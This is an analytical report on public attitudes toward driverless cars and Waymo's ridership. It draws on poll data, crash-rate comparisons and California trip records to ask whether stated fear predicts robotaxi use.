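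People can worry about driverless cars and still ride in them or want to. In the same poll, 36% of respondents had already ridden in a driverless car or would want to. That 36% and the 69% who were worried add up to 105%, so at least 5% of respondents must have been in both groups. The overlap could be much larger, since more than half of the worried respondents were only "somewhat worried".

People's beliefs about safety can be at least as negative as their feelings. Auto Service World's *Consumers cool on autonomous vehicles* describes another edition of the Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report, in which more than half of respondents called autonomous taxis dangerous, a belief about the car, and 47% called them scary, a feeling about it. Calling a car dangerous takes less thought than estimating how driverless cars would affect national road deaths.

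Asking people to choose between a human driver and a driverless car also produces a large unfavorable majority. In a separate YouGov poll of 1,002 adults, 78% would pick a taxi with a human driver over a driverless one at the same price and convenience, but only 53% rejected driverless taxis under all circumstances. So at least a quarter of the sample preferred a human driver but would accept a driverless taxi in some conditions, such as good weather. A company can win those customers without changing their preference if its car is cheaper or arrives sooner. A small discount might not be enough, though. According to CoMotion, only 19% of consumers in the Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report's poll said a $5 price difference would lead them to take the autonomous cab.

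### Attitudes in other countries

Americans are somewhat more uneasy about driverless cars than people elsewhere. Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026), in *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, used a survey of about 42,000 adults in 29 countries, who rated how comfortable they would be "being transported in a driverless car" from 0 to 10. On average, 57% were uncomfortable, meaning they answered from 0 to 3. The share was higher in the United States and highest in the Philippines. People in Japan and South Korea were consistently more comfortable.

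Differences between countries accounted for only about 5% to 7% of the variation in answers to this and two other questions about AI, so nationality is a weak predictor of how any one person feels. The national averages still differ enough for a company to care about. If the share is 6%, roughly 68% of people would be uncomfortable in a country one standard deviation more uneasy than the average, compared with about 46% in a country one standard deviation less uneasy. The fieldwork ran from late 2022 to early 2026 (the American part was in 2024), so some of the differences may reflect when people answered.

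YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found that most people in London feel uncomfortable about self-driving cars, but they tend to believe the cars will one day be as safe as human-driven ones. Americans are more divided about the distant future. In May 2026, 30% expected that in 50 years a driverless car would be safer to ride in than a car driven by an average person, and 34% expected the opposite. Only 7% thought driverless cars were already safer.

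### If robotaxis were perfectly safe

The belief that robotaxis are dangerous seems to explain only part of people's reluctance to ride in them. In the Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report's March 2026 poll, 53% of respondents said they would never ride in a robotaxi. When asked to assume that robotaxis were "100 percent safe", 42% still refused. If the 42% all came from the original refusers, about four in five of those refusers didn't change their minds.

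One explanation is that many people object to something other than the risk of a crash. When YouGov asked in May 2026 about the disadvantages of driverless taxis compared with ordinary ones, 59% chose job losses for human drivers, as many as chose technical malfunctions. Nearly half chose the lack of human assistance. Some people also never take taxis, so the safety of driverless ones doesn't affect whether they use them.

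Another explanation is that respondents didn't accept the assumption. No car is 100% safe, and someone who expects computers to fail may keep imagining a failure even when a pollster tells them to assume there won't be one, so their answer would still be about safety. The poll results don't show which explanation is right, though asking people why they refused would help. A pollster could also ask how many people would refuse a perfectly safe taxi with a human driver, and subtract that number from the total who refused.

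Either way, the result suggests that a better safety record may not persuade most people who refuse to ride in driverless cars. People who doubt a pollster's promise of perfect safety may also doubt a company's crash statistics.

### Safety beliefs and the crash record

Whether people are right about the danger is a separate question from whether their answers predict what they do. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers, using data from 2021 to 2024 for Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*). The comparison left out freeways, where Waymo did not yet operate without a driver.

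The main difficulty is that companies report minor incidents that human drivers often don't. For most of this period, federal rules required companies to report almost any contact, even a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. Human drivers fail to report about half of their crashes to the police. To make the numbers comparable, the researchers read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. They counted doubtful cases as reportable, which made the comparison less favorable to Waymo.

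This left 64 Waymo crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower. Its overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and slightly higher in Austin, where it had only two crashes.

The result depends heavily on which incidents the researchers judged too minor to count. Waymo had 372 driverless incidents on public roads, or 7.4 per million miles, which is nearly twice the human rate. The researchers removed 308 of these as minor, leaving 64. Matching the human rate would take 203 reportable crashes, so they would have had to exclude 139 incidents wrongly. That many errors seem unlikely, and studies using other methods also found lower crash rates.

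In the YouGov poll, 65% said that a car driven by an average person is currently safer to ride in than a driverless car. Given the IIHS results, they were probably wrong about Waymo, at least on the roads in the study. They answered two months before IIHS published those results, but Teoh and colleagues cite earlier studies that had reached similar conclusions.

However, YouGov asked about "a driverless car", not about Waymo. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates. The study therefore can't show whether a respondent who was thinking of another company's cars was mistaken.

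It is also difficult to compare the crash record with people's fear of being a passenger, because the Waymo car was empty in 31 of the company's 64 crashes. An empty car has no passenger to injure, which is one reason for the low rate of injury crashes. A nervous passenger would want to know the risk per mile with someone on board, but the mileage data needed to calculate this aren't available.

The human benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. That suits YouGov's question about an average person, but 72% also said that a car they drove themselves was safer than a driverless one. Some of them may be right, since a sober and attentive driver could be much safer than average, although people are poor judges of their own driving.

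The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo had no fatal crashes in the study, but human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.1 in 50 million miles. A fleet with the same fatal crash rate as human drivers would have about a one-in-three chance of having none over that distance. Showing with 95% confidence that Waymo's rate is lower would take roughly 136 million miles without a fatal crash. Waymo has driven many more miles since 2024, so later data could give a clearer answer.

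YouGov's question about deaths and injuries is even harder to check, because it is about a future in which driverless cars are widespread. They would be driving on freeways and in cities where Waymo has never operated, and other companies would have built many of them. The number of deaths and injuries also depends on how much people travel. If Waymo's 68% lower crash rate held everywhere, total traffic would have to more than triple before crashes returned to their old level. If the 35% reduction in San Francisco held everywhere instead, traffic would have to grow by just over half.

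## How many people ride in robotaxis, and what limits the number?

Waymo is by far the largest robotaxi company in the United States. It doesn't publish regular ride counts, but it occasionally announces that its weekly total has passed a round number. The last two figures in the table come from Levin's *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*.

| Date | Paid rides a week | Weekly rides added per month since the previous row | Monthly growth |
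|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 50,000 | | |
| August 2024 | 100,000 | 17,000 | 26% |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | 19,000 | 12% |
| March 2026 | 500,000 | 23,000 | 6.5% |

Waymo's ridership rose tenfold in 22 months, and the growth was closer to linear than exponential. The company added only slightly more rides per month at the end of the period than at the start, so its percentage growth fell by three quarters. Steady growth like this would occur if Waymo added cars at a fairly steady rate and filled them, though other explanations could fit the four data points equally well.

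The public figure has barely changed since. In November 2026 Waymo was still giving "more than half a million trips a week", according to Popa (2026), *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*. In a July review of the company's progress, Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Waymo's parent company Alphabet, mentioned Waymo's new vehicle but gave no ride count (Pichai (2026), *Q2 2026 earnings call*).

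Waymo's target is a million rides a week by the end of 2026. Reaching that from its March level would have taken growth of about 8% a month, slightly faster than its growth over the previous year. FutureSearch, a forecasting service that uses AI, calls reaching the target "highly improbable" and expects Alphabet to report about 650,000 weekly rides early in 2027. It estimates that the actual figure in late November was already between 550,000 and 700,000, because Waymo's weekly driverless miles had grown by about half since the spring.

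State records allow a rough check on that estimate. California had about 330,000 weekly rides in April and 357,000 in September. If the national total was about 500,000 in the spring, the other states had about 170,000. With California at its September level, the other states would need between 193,000 and 343,000 weekly rides for the total to fall within FutureSearch's range. The bottom of the range seems easy to reach, since Waymo opened in several new cities during the year. To reach the top, rides outside California would have to have doubled since the spring.

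### Other companies

In China, Baidu's Apollo Go gave 3.4 million fully driverless rides in the last quarter of 2025, according to Sacra's *Robotaxi Profitability Hinges on Utilization*. That is about 260,000 a week, when Waymo was giving somewhere between 250,000 and 400,000. Baidu's figure covers driverless rides and Waymo's covers paid ones, so the two may not be strictly comparable.

A ride total for Tesla would be hard to interpret because some of its "robotaxis" have people at the wheel, and a nervous person might well accept a ride with a Tesla employee in the front seat but refuse one in a driverless Waymo. TechCrunch reported that Tesla employees drive the cars in the San Francisco Bay Area with the help of the company's Full Self-Driving software. Tesla's service in Austin had only a few cars without a human safety monitor in March 2026, and it expanded to Dallas and Houston the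 next month.

Zoox runs cars without drivers, but its San Francisco service was free and went only to set destinations, as Molla noted in *Tesla's Robotaxi is way cheaper than Uber, Lyft, or Waymo*. A free ride is weaker evidence of demand than a paid one, since people will try many things once if they cost nothing. California bars companies with pilot permits from charging fares, so Zoox had to begin its paid rides in another state, in August 2026. Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo* counts 315,000 paid robotaxi trips a week in California in June, all of them Waymo's.

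### How many people have ever ridden

In February 2026, 5% of American adults told Pew Research Center that they ride in driverless cars. The Transportation Heartbeat of America, the survey that Batur and Pendyala describe, found 7% at about the same time.

Part of the gap could be chance. Samples this large have a margin of error of roughly half a point around such small percentages, or somewhat more after weighting, and rounding could make a gap of 1.1 points look like two. The wording of the questions may matter more. Pew's question can be read as being about habit, so some people who had ridden only once may have said no. The Heartbeat question was about comfort in an "autonomous vehicle", a term that many people would apply to a friend's Tesla. When something is this rare, a few mistaken answers change the result a lot. If 5% of people have ridden and 2% of the rest wrongly say they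 have, the survey result will be about 7%.

Even 5% may be too high. Interpolating linearly between Waymo's announcements gives about 21 million rides from May 2024 to the time of Pew's survey. *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim) found an average of 1.4 passengers per trip in California. At that rate, Waymo carried about 30 million passengers, counting each person once per trip. Five percent of American adults is about 13 million people, who would have taken just over two trips each. At 7%, the average would be 1.6.

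Those averages seem low for Waymo, which has enough regular customers to sell them a $29.99 monthly membership (Popa, 2026, *Waymo launches a $29.99/month subscription for its most frequent robotaxi riders*). Some of the passengers were also children or foreign visitors, whom neither survey covers. On the other hand, some Americans will have ridden before May 2024, with another company, or abroad. Most likely, both surveys count some people as riders who have only been in a car with driver assistance. This matters when comparing riders with non-riders, because a few million misclassified people would make up a large share of the "riders".

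### How many willing people Waymo needs

In Pew's survey, 7% of adults, or about 19 million people, said they would be extremely or very comfortable in a driverless car. If each ride carried a different person, Waymo would need fewer than 3% of this group each week to fill 500,000 rides, and about 5% to fill a million. It would have enough customers even if the other 93% of adults never rode.

But most of those 19 million people don't live where Waymo operates. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) lists the company's service areas in September 2026, which range from about 50 square miles in Houston to 350 in Phoenix and total about 1,600 square miles. If these areas average 5,000 residents per square mile, which is only a guess at a typical urban density, about 8 million people live in them, including about 6 million adults. The table applies Pew's national percentages to those adults.

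| Group | Adults | Rides per adult per week, at 500,000 rides |
|---|---|---|
| Very comfortable, whole country | 19 million | 0.03 |
| At least somewhat comfortable, whole country | 61 million | 0.01 |
| Very comfortable, service areas | 420,000 | 1.2 |
| At least somewhat comfortable, service areas | 1.4 million | 0.36 |

If only very comfortable residents rode, each would have to take more than one ride a week. Even with twice the population density, each would need a ride about every 12 days. Some people use taxis that often, but most adults don't, however comfortable they are with robots. So the national calculation is less reassuring for Waymo than it looks. The company must be getting rides from visitors, from residents who are only somewhat comfortable or are uncomfortable, from a small number of very frequent riders, or from cities where people are much more comfortable than the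 national average.

Some evidence suggests that people who take up robotaxis were already frequent rideshare users. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) used emailed receipts to track Uber customers in Los Angeles, the Bay Area and Phoenix. Those who took up Waymo had been taking 72% more Uber trips before they tried it than those who didn't. The sample included only 268 Waymo adopters, and people who let a company read their receipts may be unusual, but heavy users of taxis are probably also heavy users of robotaxis.

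### Why growth used to depend on supply

Waymo's long-run growth has followed its expansion into new markets. It had commercial service in three cities at the start of 2025 and ten markets by March 2026. It could not open everywhere because only about half the country permits driverless cars, according to Axios' *Why Waymo could face roadblocks* (2026).

The best evidence that customers were already waiting for robotaxis comes from California, where companies must report their trips and mileage to the state's Public Utilities Commission. Abdelhalim analyzed these reports from August 2023 to December 2025. Waymo completed nearly 14 million trips in that period, and trips grew by an average of 15% a month. Monthly growth reached 50% in mid-2024, when Waymo expanded in Los Angeles and removed the waitlist in San Francisco. Public attitudes toward driverless cars are very unlikely to have changed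 enough in a month to explain that increase, so many of these riders must have been willing already.

Trips and total miles grew at almost exactly the same rate over the whole period. This could be because the company fills whatever cars it adds, or because it adds cars when it expects more customers. If the company forecast demand well, the data would look the same either way. Distinguishing the two explanations requires a period in which the numbers of cars and customers moved in different directions, as they did in California in the summer of 2026.

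### The summer dip in California

Ordinary customers could first take a Waymo on the freeway in November 2025. The company paused these trips the following May, after its cars drove into construction zones, and began gradually restoring them in late July. Hubbard tracked ridership using the state's data.

| Period in 2026 | Waymo rides a week in California |
|---|---|
| April | 330,400 |
| June | 315,000 |
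| July and August, average | 288,000 |
| September | 357,000 |

Waymo's rides fell by 13% between April and the July–August period, then rose by 24% in September to the highest level yet. Over the third quarter, Waymo gave 3% fewer rides than in the second but drove 18% more miles. The share of miles without a passenger rose from 41.1% to 47.9%.

Passenger miles rose by about 5% even though the number of rides fell, because the average ride lengthened from 3.93 miles to 4.25. But Waymo's cars drove about 5 million more miles than in the second quarter, and more than four fifths of those extra miles were without passengers.

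One explanation for the dip is that Waymo had more cars than its customers needed. Its fleet kept growing while rides fell, so a shortage of cars can't have caused the dip unless the cars were in the wrong places. Growth had also been slowing before the pause. Business Insider's *Waymo's Bumpy Month* (2026) cites an analysis in which the monthly gain in California shrank from 14,800 weekly rides in January to 2,700 in March. The article links this to Waymo moving resources to other regions, which would mean supply caused the slowdown.

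Hubbard thinks the freeway pause best explains the dip, and the timing supports this. Trips across the Bay Area are much slower on surface streets, so some customers would have taken an Uber instead. Slower trips also tie up cars for longer. The pause therefore reduced both demand and the number of trips each car could make, so it is hard to classify as a supply limit or a demand limit. It may also have left cars poorly distributed, which would add to the empty miles.

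Waymo was also preparing to expand. Huneycutt (2026), an official at the Public Utilities Commission, wrote a letter on August 14 about the status of Waymo's request to operate in more of Northern and Southern California. The commission approved the request, and the area that Waymo reports on then grew from five counties to 18. Miles driven with no ride assigned rose by 50% in the quarter. Waymo's cars may have driven some of those miles to prepare for the new territory, and those miles would not reflect how many people wanted a ride.

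A regulatory delay may have made the dip look worse. Ars Technica's *Free Waymo rides in California?* (2026) reports that Waymo could not yet charge Californians for rides in its new vehicle, the Ojai, which began carrying passengers in June. If the state's count leaves out those free rides, ridership fell by less than the table shows.

News reports of cars driving into construction zones could also have scared some riders away. But ridership reached a record within about two months of the freeways starting to reopen, so any such effect was small or short-lived. It seems more likely that most of the missing riders wanted a quicker trip than Waymo could offer.

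On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after further incidents in work zones, and Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market. This provides a second test of the freeway explanation. If total rides drop again while the fleet grows, that explanation will look stronger, but if they hold steady, something else probably kept people away in July and August. Bay Area storms also interrupted service in late November, so any drop could be partly due to the weather.

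A taxi has to drive to each pickup, so the share of empty miles doesn't directly measure surplus cars. Abdelhalim cites an estimate that Uber and Lyft cars in conventional service also travel more than 40% of their miles without a fare. Demand also varies over the day. Human drivers can go home at 2 p.m., as Sacra points out, but Waymo's cars stay in the fleet regardless of demand. The company can therefore have too few cars on Friday evening and too many on Tuesday afternoon, which would explain how it can sell priority pickups to its members while nearly half its miles are empty.

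Los Angeles may have more unused robotaxi capacity than San Francisco. Sacra's *Waymo vs. Tesla vs. Baidu* estimates about 250,000 weekly rides in San Francisco and 90,000 in Los Angeles. Herger lists fleets of at least 1,200 and 900 cars, which works out to about 30 rides per car per day in San Francisco and 14 in Los Angeles. Weaker demand is only one possible reason for the difference, since Los Angeles trips may take longer and the ride counts are a private firm's estimates.

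Robotaxis still have plenty of taxi business to win. Donnelly estimates that Uber and Lyft provide 25 to 27 million trips a month in California. Waymo provided 1.5 million in its record September, about 6% as many.

### Fares and waiting times

Waymo has been charging more than Uber, which suggests that riders don't need a discount to get into a car without a driver. Obi, an app that compares fares, analyzed nearly 95,000 rides in San Francisco and the South Bay between late November 2025 and January 1, 2026. The fares below come from Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026) and the wait times from TechCrunch.

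| Service | Average fare | Average wait, in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | $19.69 | 5.74 |
| Uber | $17.47 | 3.15 |
| Lyft | $15.47 | 5.14 |
| Tesla (with a human in the car) | $8.17 | 15.32 |

Waymo cost 12.7% more than Uber and 27.3% more than Lyft, and customers waited longer for it. Some evidently see the lack of a driver as an advantage. Sacra observes that a human driver can cancel, take a wrong turn or make small talk. A driver may also expect a tip, which weakens the evidence that riders pay a premium for Waymo. A 13% tip would bring the average Uber fare up to Waymo's, while a Lyft passenger would have to tip 27%.

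Tesla's low fare doesn't show what people would pay for a driverless ride, because a human was in the car and the company was probably subsidizing the service.

Waymo's price premium over Uber and Lyft has shrunk since mid-2025, when it was 30% to 40%, according to The Rideshare Guy's *Waymo Narrows Price Gap With Uber and Lyft*. Waymo may have cut fares because it was running out of people willing to pay the higher price, or to compete. But its average wait rose from 4.28 minutes to 5.74 between April 2025 and the following winter, which suggests that demand was still growing faster than the fleet. These figures predate the summer of 2026, when empty miles rose, so they don't show whether demand is still outgrowing the fleet.

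Waymo can charge a premium even though YouGov found that most Americans would pick a human driver at the same price. It provides about 6% as many trips as Uber and Lyft in its largest market, so it can sell only to people who like the service enough to pay extra. Everyone else's views have little effect on the price until Waymo needs their business.

Waymo may soon need more riders who are now uneasy about robotaxis. It reportedly wanted 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027, though it had only about 4,500 in November 2026 (Stumpf (2026), *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). At the rate of 500,000 weekly rides for 4,000 cars, a fleet of 20,000 would provide 2.5 million rides a week. That would be about six a week for every adult in the September 2026 service areas who is very comfortable with robotaxis. Waymo is enlarging those areas, and added nearly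 250 square miles in five cities in October (Lambert (2026), *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). But unless the population it serves grows almost as fast as the fleet, stated fear could start to limit ridership, which it hasn't done so far.

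## Do people who say they are uncomfortable stay out of robotaxis?

Most people who say they are uncomfortable stay out of robotaxis, but so do most people who say they are comfortable. In two national surveys from early 2026, about 97% of the less comfortable adults had never ridden in a driverless car, compared with 70% to 80% of the more comfortable ones. Riders are still much more likely than non-riders to say they are comfortable. Forecasters need to know how much of this difference existed before the riders took their first ride, but that is less clear.

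### How many comfortable people have ridden

Pew Research Center found that 40% of people who had ridden in a driverless car were extremely or very comfortable with the idea of riding in one, compared with 5% of people who had not. Identifying riders from their survey answers requires a different figure, the share of comfortable people who have ridden, which can be very different from 40% when riders are rare.

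Bayes' rule, a formula for reversing probabilities of this kind, gives the answer. It is easiest to follow with 1,000 adults.

1. Pew's figure of 5% means that 50 of the 1,000 have ridden and about 950 have not.
2. Of the 50 riders, 40% are very comfortable, which makes 20 people.
3. Of the 950 non-riders, 5% are very comfortable, which makes about 48 people.
4. That gives 68 very comfortable people, of whom 20, or about 30%, have ridden.
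5. The remaining 932 people include the other 30 riders, or about 3%.

The total of 68 agrees with the 7% of all adults who told Pew they would be very comfortable. The formula does the same calculation by multiplying the share of riders who are comfortable by the share of adults who have ridden, then dividing by the share of adults who are comfortable: 0.40 × 0.05 ÷ 0.0675 ≈ 0.30.

Very comfortable adults were about nine times as likely to have ridden as everyone else. Yet 60% of riders came from the less comfortable group, because it was 14 times as large. Similarly, most buyers in purchase surveys had said they had no plans to buy.

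The Heartbeat survey that Batur and Pendyala describe used a looser definition of comfort, which included people who were "somewhat comfortable" riding alone. It counted 72% of riders and 21% of non-riders as comfortable. With 70 riders in every 1,000 adults, that makes about 50 comfortable riders and 195 comfortable non-riders. About 21% of comfortable people had therefore ridden, compared with about 3% of the others (20 of 754).

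| | Pew | Heartbeat |
|---|---|---|
| Answers counted as comfortable | Extremely or very | Very or somewhat |
| Comfortable adults who have ridden | 30% | 21% |
| Other adults who have ridden | 3% | 3% |
| Riders outside the comfortable group | 60% | 28% |
| Discrimination score (0.5 is worthless, 1 is perfect) | 0.68 | 0.76 |

The looser definition includes more of the riders, but a smaller share of the people it includes have ridden. Neither question is much use for guessing whether a particular person has ridden. Counting only the very comfortable adults as riders would be right for about 92% of Pew's sample, while guessing that nobody had ridden would be right for about 95%.

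Many of the riders in Pew's 60% were probably somewhat comfortable. In the Heartbeat survey, only 28% of riders were outside the comfortable group, and some of those may have chosen the middle of the five-point scale, so uncomfortable riders may be fairly uncommon.

Some self-described riders have probably only been in a car with driver assistance. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026), a survey of 2,898 American vehicle owners, found that only 58% could correctly identify full automation. If two in seven of the Heartbeat survey's self-described riders were mistaken, and were no more comfortable than other non-riders, then about 92% of the real riders were comfortable, compared with 72% of all self-described riders. The correction is probably smaller, because people who have enjoyed a ride in a friend's Tesla may be more comfortable than average. But such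 errors would still tend to make comfort look like a weaker predictor than it is.

### Who the riders are

Robotaxi use also varies with age, education, gender and income. Batur and Pendyala report that 12.8% of adults aged 25 to 44 had ridden in one, compared with 1.1% of those aged 65 and over, a larger ratio than the one between comfortable people and everyone else. The share was 18.1% among people with graduate degrees and 3.1% among those with some college or an associate degree. Men were more than twice as likely to have ridden as women (10.2% and 4.1%), and people in the highest-income households were nearly four times as likely as those in the lowest.

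Many of the same groups are also more comfortable. Graduate-degree holders were about three times as likely to be comfortable as people with a high school education or less. So comfort might predict riding partly because educated people tend to be more comfortable and also use taxis often.

A rough calculation suggests that education explains little of the gap in comfort between riders and non-riders. Suppose that 15% of adults have a graduate degree, that half of them are comfortable with robotaxis, compared with a fifth of other adults, and that comfort doesn't affect who rides within either group. Because graduates ride more, 32% of riders would then be comfortable, compared with 24% of non-riders. The actual figures are 72% and 21%. Age, income and location would widen the calculated gap, but they overlap with education, so all four together would probably still leave much of the actual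 gap unexplained.

### Safety ratings and use in Los Angeles

A survey of a single county removes some of the differences in access to robotaxis that complicate national surveys. The University of Southern California's LABarometer survey asked 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County about their travel between February and May 2026. The respondents belong to a panel that the university recruits from random postal addresses, and the university lends a tablet to anyone without internet access (Thomas and Sandlin, 2026, *Mobility & Sustainability Tracking Report, Waves 1-6*).

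Over the previous year, 5% had used a robotaxi in Los Angeles and 28% had used a service with a driver, such as Uber or Lyft. The two groups of users had similar profiles. People under 40 and people with a bachelor's degree were more likely to use robotaxis, even after the researchers controlled for income. White and Black residents were also more likely to use them than residents of other racial or ethnic groups.

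The survey asked separately about safety from accidents and safety from harassment or crime.

| Rated "safe" or "very safe" | From accidents or injuries | From harassment or crime |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi | 9% | 23% |
| Uber or Lyft | 12% | 17% |
| Bus | 19% | 12% |
| Metro | 23% | 6% |

Robotaxis had the lowest rating for accidents of any form of transportation, but their rating was not statistically significantly different from that of Uber or Lyft. If these ratings determined use, robotaxis would have had about three quarters as many users as Uber and Lyft. They had fewer than a fifth as many, so something else must account for most of the gap in use. Availability is the obvious candidate. LAist's *Waymos are everywhere in much of LA* reports that Waymo did not serve any major airport, the San Fernando or San Gabriel valleys, or most of the rest of the county.

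People also often use forms of transport that they do not rate as safe. Only 27% of residents called private vehicles safe from accidents, which was the best rating, but 91% had used one in the past year, so at least 64% had used one without calling them safe. In the tracking report, where the safety measure was not specifically about accidents, 77% called private vehicles safe. Asking about accidents evidently makes people think about everything that can go wrong on the road, and the 9% for robotaxis would probably be higher on the more general measure too.

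A low safety rating matters less when the alternative is rated almost as low. Someone going home from a bar at midnight may be choosing between a Waymo and an Uber. If *B* stands for how useful each ride is to that person and *F* for how much they fear it, they will choose the robotaxi when

*B*(robotaxi) − *F*(robotaxi) > *B*(Uber) − *F*(Uber).

Being equally afraid of a robotaxi and an Uber doesn't change which one a person chooses. Someone who is quite afraid of both will take the robotaxi if it is slightly more useful, while someone who is only mildly afraid of the robotaxi might refuse it if they aren't afraid of the Uber at all.

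Someone who could drive would also compare a robotaxi with a private vehicle, and private vehicles were 18 points ahead of robotaxis on accidents in the Los Angeles ratings. Fear may therefore keep many people in their own cars while having little effect on how the remaining customers choose between Waymo and Uber. A poll of all adults would mostly measure the fear of people who were never going to take either kind of taxi.

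Safety from harassment gives some people a reason to prefer robotaxis. Among women in the Los Angeles survey, 21% considered robotaxis safe from harassment or crime, while 13% considered Uber and Lyft safe. Men rated the two almost equally, at 25% and 23%. A question that asked only about "safety" would mix these answers with worries about crashes.

This advantage has not made most women prefer robotaxis. In the Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report's poll, 56% of women in Waymo's service areas were more worried about the safety of the technology than about harassment or assault by a human driver, according to InsideEVs. Outside those areas, the figure was 69%. Women are also less likely than men to have ridden in a robotaxi. But up to 44% of women in the service areas did not rank the technology as the greater worry, which leaves Waymo many possible customers.

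People's preferences also depend on the kind of trip. JD Power's *Skepticism to Advocacy* (2024) asked people to imagine that a robotaxi and an ordinary rideshare cost the same. Riders preferred a human driver for a trip through an unfamiliar area, but 77% preferred the robotaxi for a private conversation in the car. The same person can choose differently depending on the trip, so a single question about comfort cannot show which service they will book for a given trip.

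### What predicts choices in Wuhan

Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis are widely available and cheap in Wuhan, China. *From Trial to Deployment* (Cai and Wang, 2026) surveyed 336 people there to study what leads people to choose robotaxis. The researchers handed out questionnaires at more than 40 pick-up and drop-off points in October 2024, then ran an online survey in March 2025.

Respondents ranked four ways of making each of ten trips, using prices and travel times from real apps. For one 4.7-kilometer rush-hour trip, the options were a robotaxi for 10.42 yuan and 19 minutes, an ordinary taxi for 12 yuan and 18 minutes, public transport, or a private car. The study measured adoption as the number of trips for which a person ranked the robotaxi first. About half of the respondents ranked it first for at least five of the ten trips.

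Respondents also rated how much they agreed with 25 statements on topics such as safety, price and comfort. Cai and Wang used factor analysis, which groups answers that tend to go together, to reduce these ratings and the respondents' demographic details to six factors. They then used a structural equation model, a set of linked regressions, to estimate how each factor related to the number of times respondents chose a robotaxi.

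In the study's model, the factor labeled "cost sensitivity" (coefficient 0.79) and intention (0.29) had the strongest positive effects on choosing robotaxis. The coefficient for trust and policy support was negative. Taken at face value, this would mean that people who trusted robotaxis more chose them less, after accounting for the other factors.

The estimates are far too uncertain to support any of this. A t-value shows how large an estimate is relative to its uncertainty, and researchers usually want at least 2. The t-values here were 0.44 for cost and 0.42 for intention, so the data are also compatible with no effect or an effect in the opposite direction. The model fits the data well overall, but a model can do that even when its individual coefficients are imprecise. Trust and intention may overlap too much for the model to separate them.

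The label "cost sensitivity" is also misleading. The statement most closely tied to that factor was that the person would keep using robotaxis frequently even if fares matched or slightly exceeded ordinary taxi fares. People who agree with this are *less* sensitive to cost. If the coefficient were reliable, it would show only that people willing to pay full price choose robotaxis more often.

In Wuhan, about 66% of respondents agreed that robotaxis were safe, and 59% planned to use them regularly. But only 36% said they would keep using them often if fares rose to taxi levels. Much of the planned use seems to have depended on low prices, even among people who thought the cars were safe.

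These percentages aren't representative of Wuhan as a whole. Handing out questionnaires at pick-up points favors people who were already using the service, most respondents were in their twenties or thirties, and ordinary ride-hailing drivers often refused to take part. But 40% of the 336 respondents had never ridden in a robotaxi, so the paper's abstract is wrong to describe them all as actual users. Respondents chose between imagined trips, which measures stated intention even if the prices are realistic, so the study cannot show whether trust predicts who rides in a robotaxi.

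In one field experiment that observed people in a car, Del Re, Sauer and colleagues (2024, *Want a Ride?*) found that attitudes to autonomous driving did not affect how often participants intervened in the driving or where they looked. But the experiment had only twelve participants. With so few, a correlation has to reach about .58 to be statistically significant, and attitudes correlate with behavior at only about .30 on average, so a study of this size would miss a typical effect about 85% of the time. The participants had also all agreed to get in, so the results are weak evidence about who would refuse.

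### Selection and exposure

Riders could be more comfortable than non-riders for two reasons. People who were already more comfortable may have been more likely to ride (a selection effect), or riding in the cars or seeing them may have made people more comfortable (an exposure effect). The distinction matters for forecasting because asking people about their comfort before they have ridden helps predict who will ride only if there is a selection effect.

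Selection alone could produce a large gap in confidence between riders and non-riders. Suppose 40 people in a town of 100 are confident in driverless cars. If 20 of them take a ride and five of the other 60 do, then 80% of riders are confident but only 27% of non-riders are, even though nobody has changed their mind. Part of the gap arises because most of the people who leave the non-rider group are confident, which lowers the confident share of that group from 40% to 27%.

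JD Power's results from August 2024 are difficult to interpret. Confidence in riding in a fully self-driving vehicle was 76% among people who had ridden in a robotaxi, 34% among non-riders who had seen robotaxis operating in their city, and 20% among non-riders nationally. JD Power treats the difference between 20% and 34% as evidence that seeing the cars improves confidence. That may be true, but companies also chose those cities, perhaps partly because residents liked new technology, and the most confident residents had already left the non-rider group by becoming riders.

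Exposure had little visible effect on national confidence over the next two years. In April 2026, fewer than one in four vehicle owners told JD Power they were comfortable riding in a fully self-driving vehicle, and its confidence index was 39 out of 100, the same as in 2024. Exposure could still have had a large effect on riders, who are too few to move a national average much.

There is some evidence for both effects. JD Power (2023) describes robotaxi riders as people who adopt new technology early, which suggests that they are a self-selected group. It also reports that 47% of them gained trust during a ride, although people don't always remember accurately how they felt beforehand.

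The Heartbeat survey contains a further hint of selection. Riders were about three times as likely as non-riders to be comfortable riding alone in a driverless car, but more than four times as likely to be comfortable sharing one with strangers. The larger gap is odd because an ordinary Waymo trip gives no practice at sharing a car with strangers. Perhaps people who try robotaxis are more easygoing to begin with, although riders were just as likely as non-riders to want a way to take manual control.

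*Behavioral acceptance of automated vehicles* (Nazari, Noruzoliaee and Mohammadian, 2023) estimates safety concern and acceptance together to allow for hidden traits that influence both. A cautious personality, for example, could make someone both more worried about safety and less willing to accept an automated vehicle, even if the worry itself had no effect. The model uses Californians' stated preferences, so it can help explain intentions but not who actually rode.

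### What happens when people take a first ride

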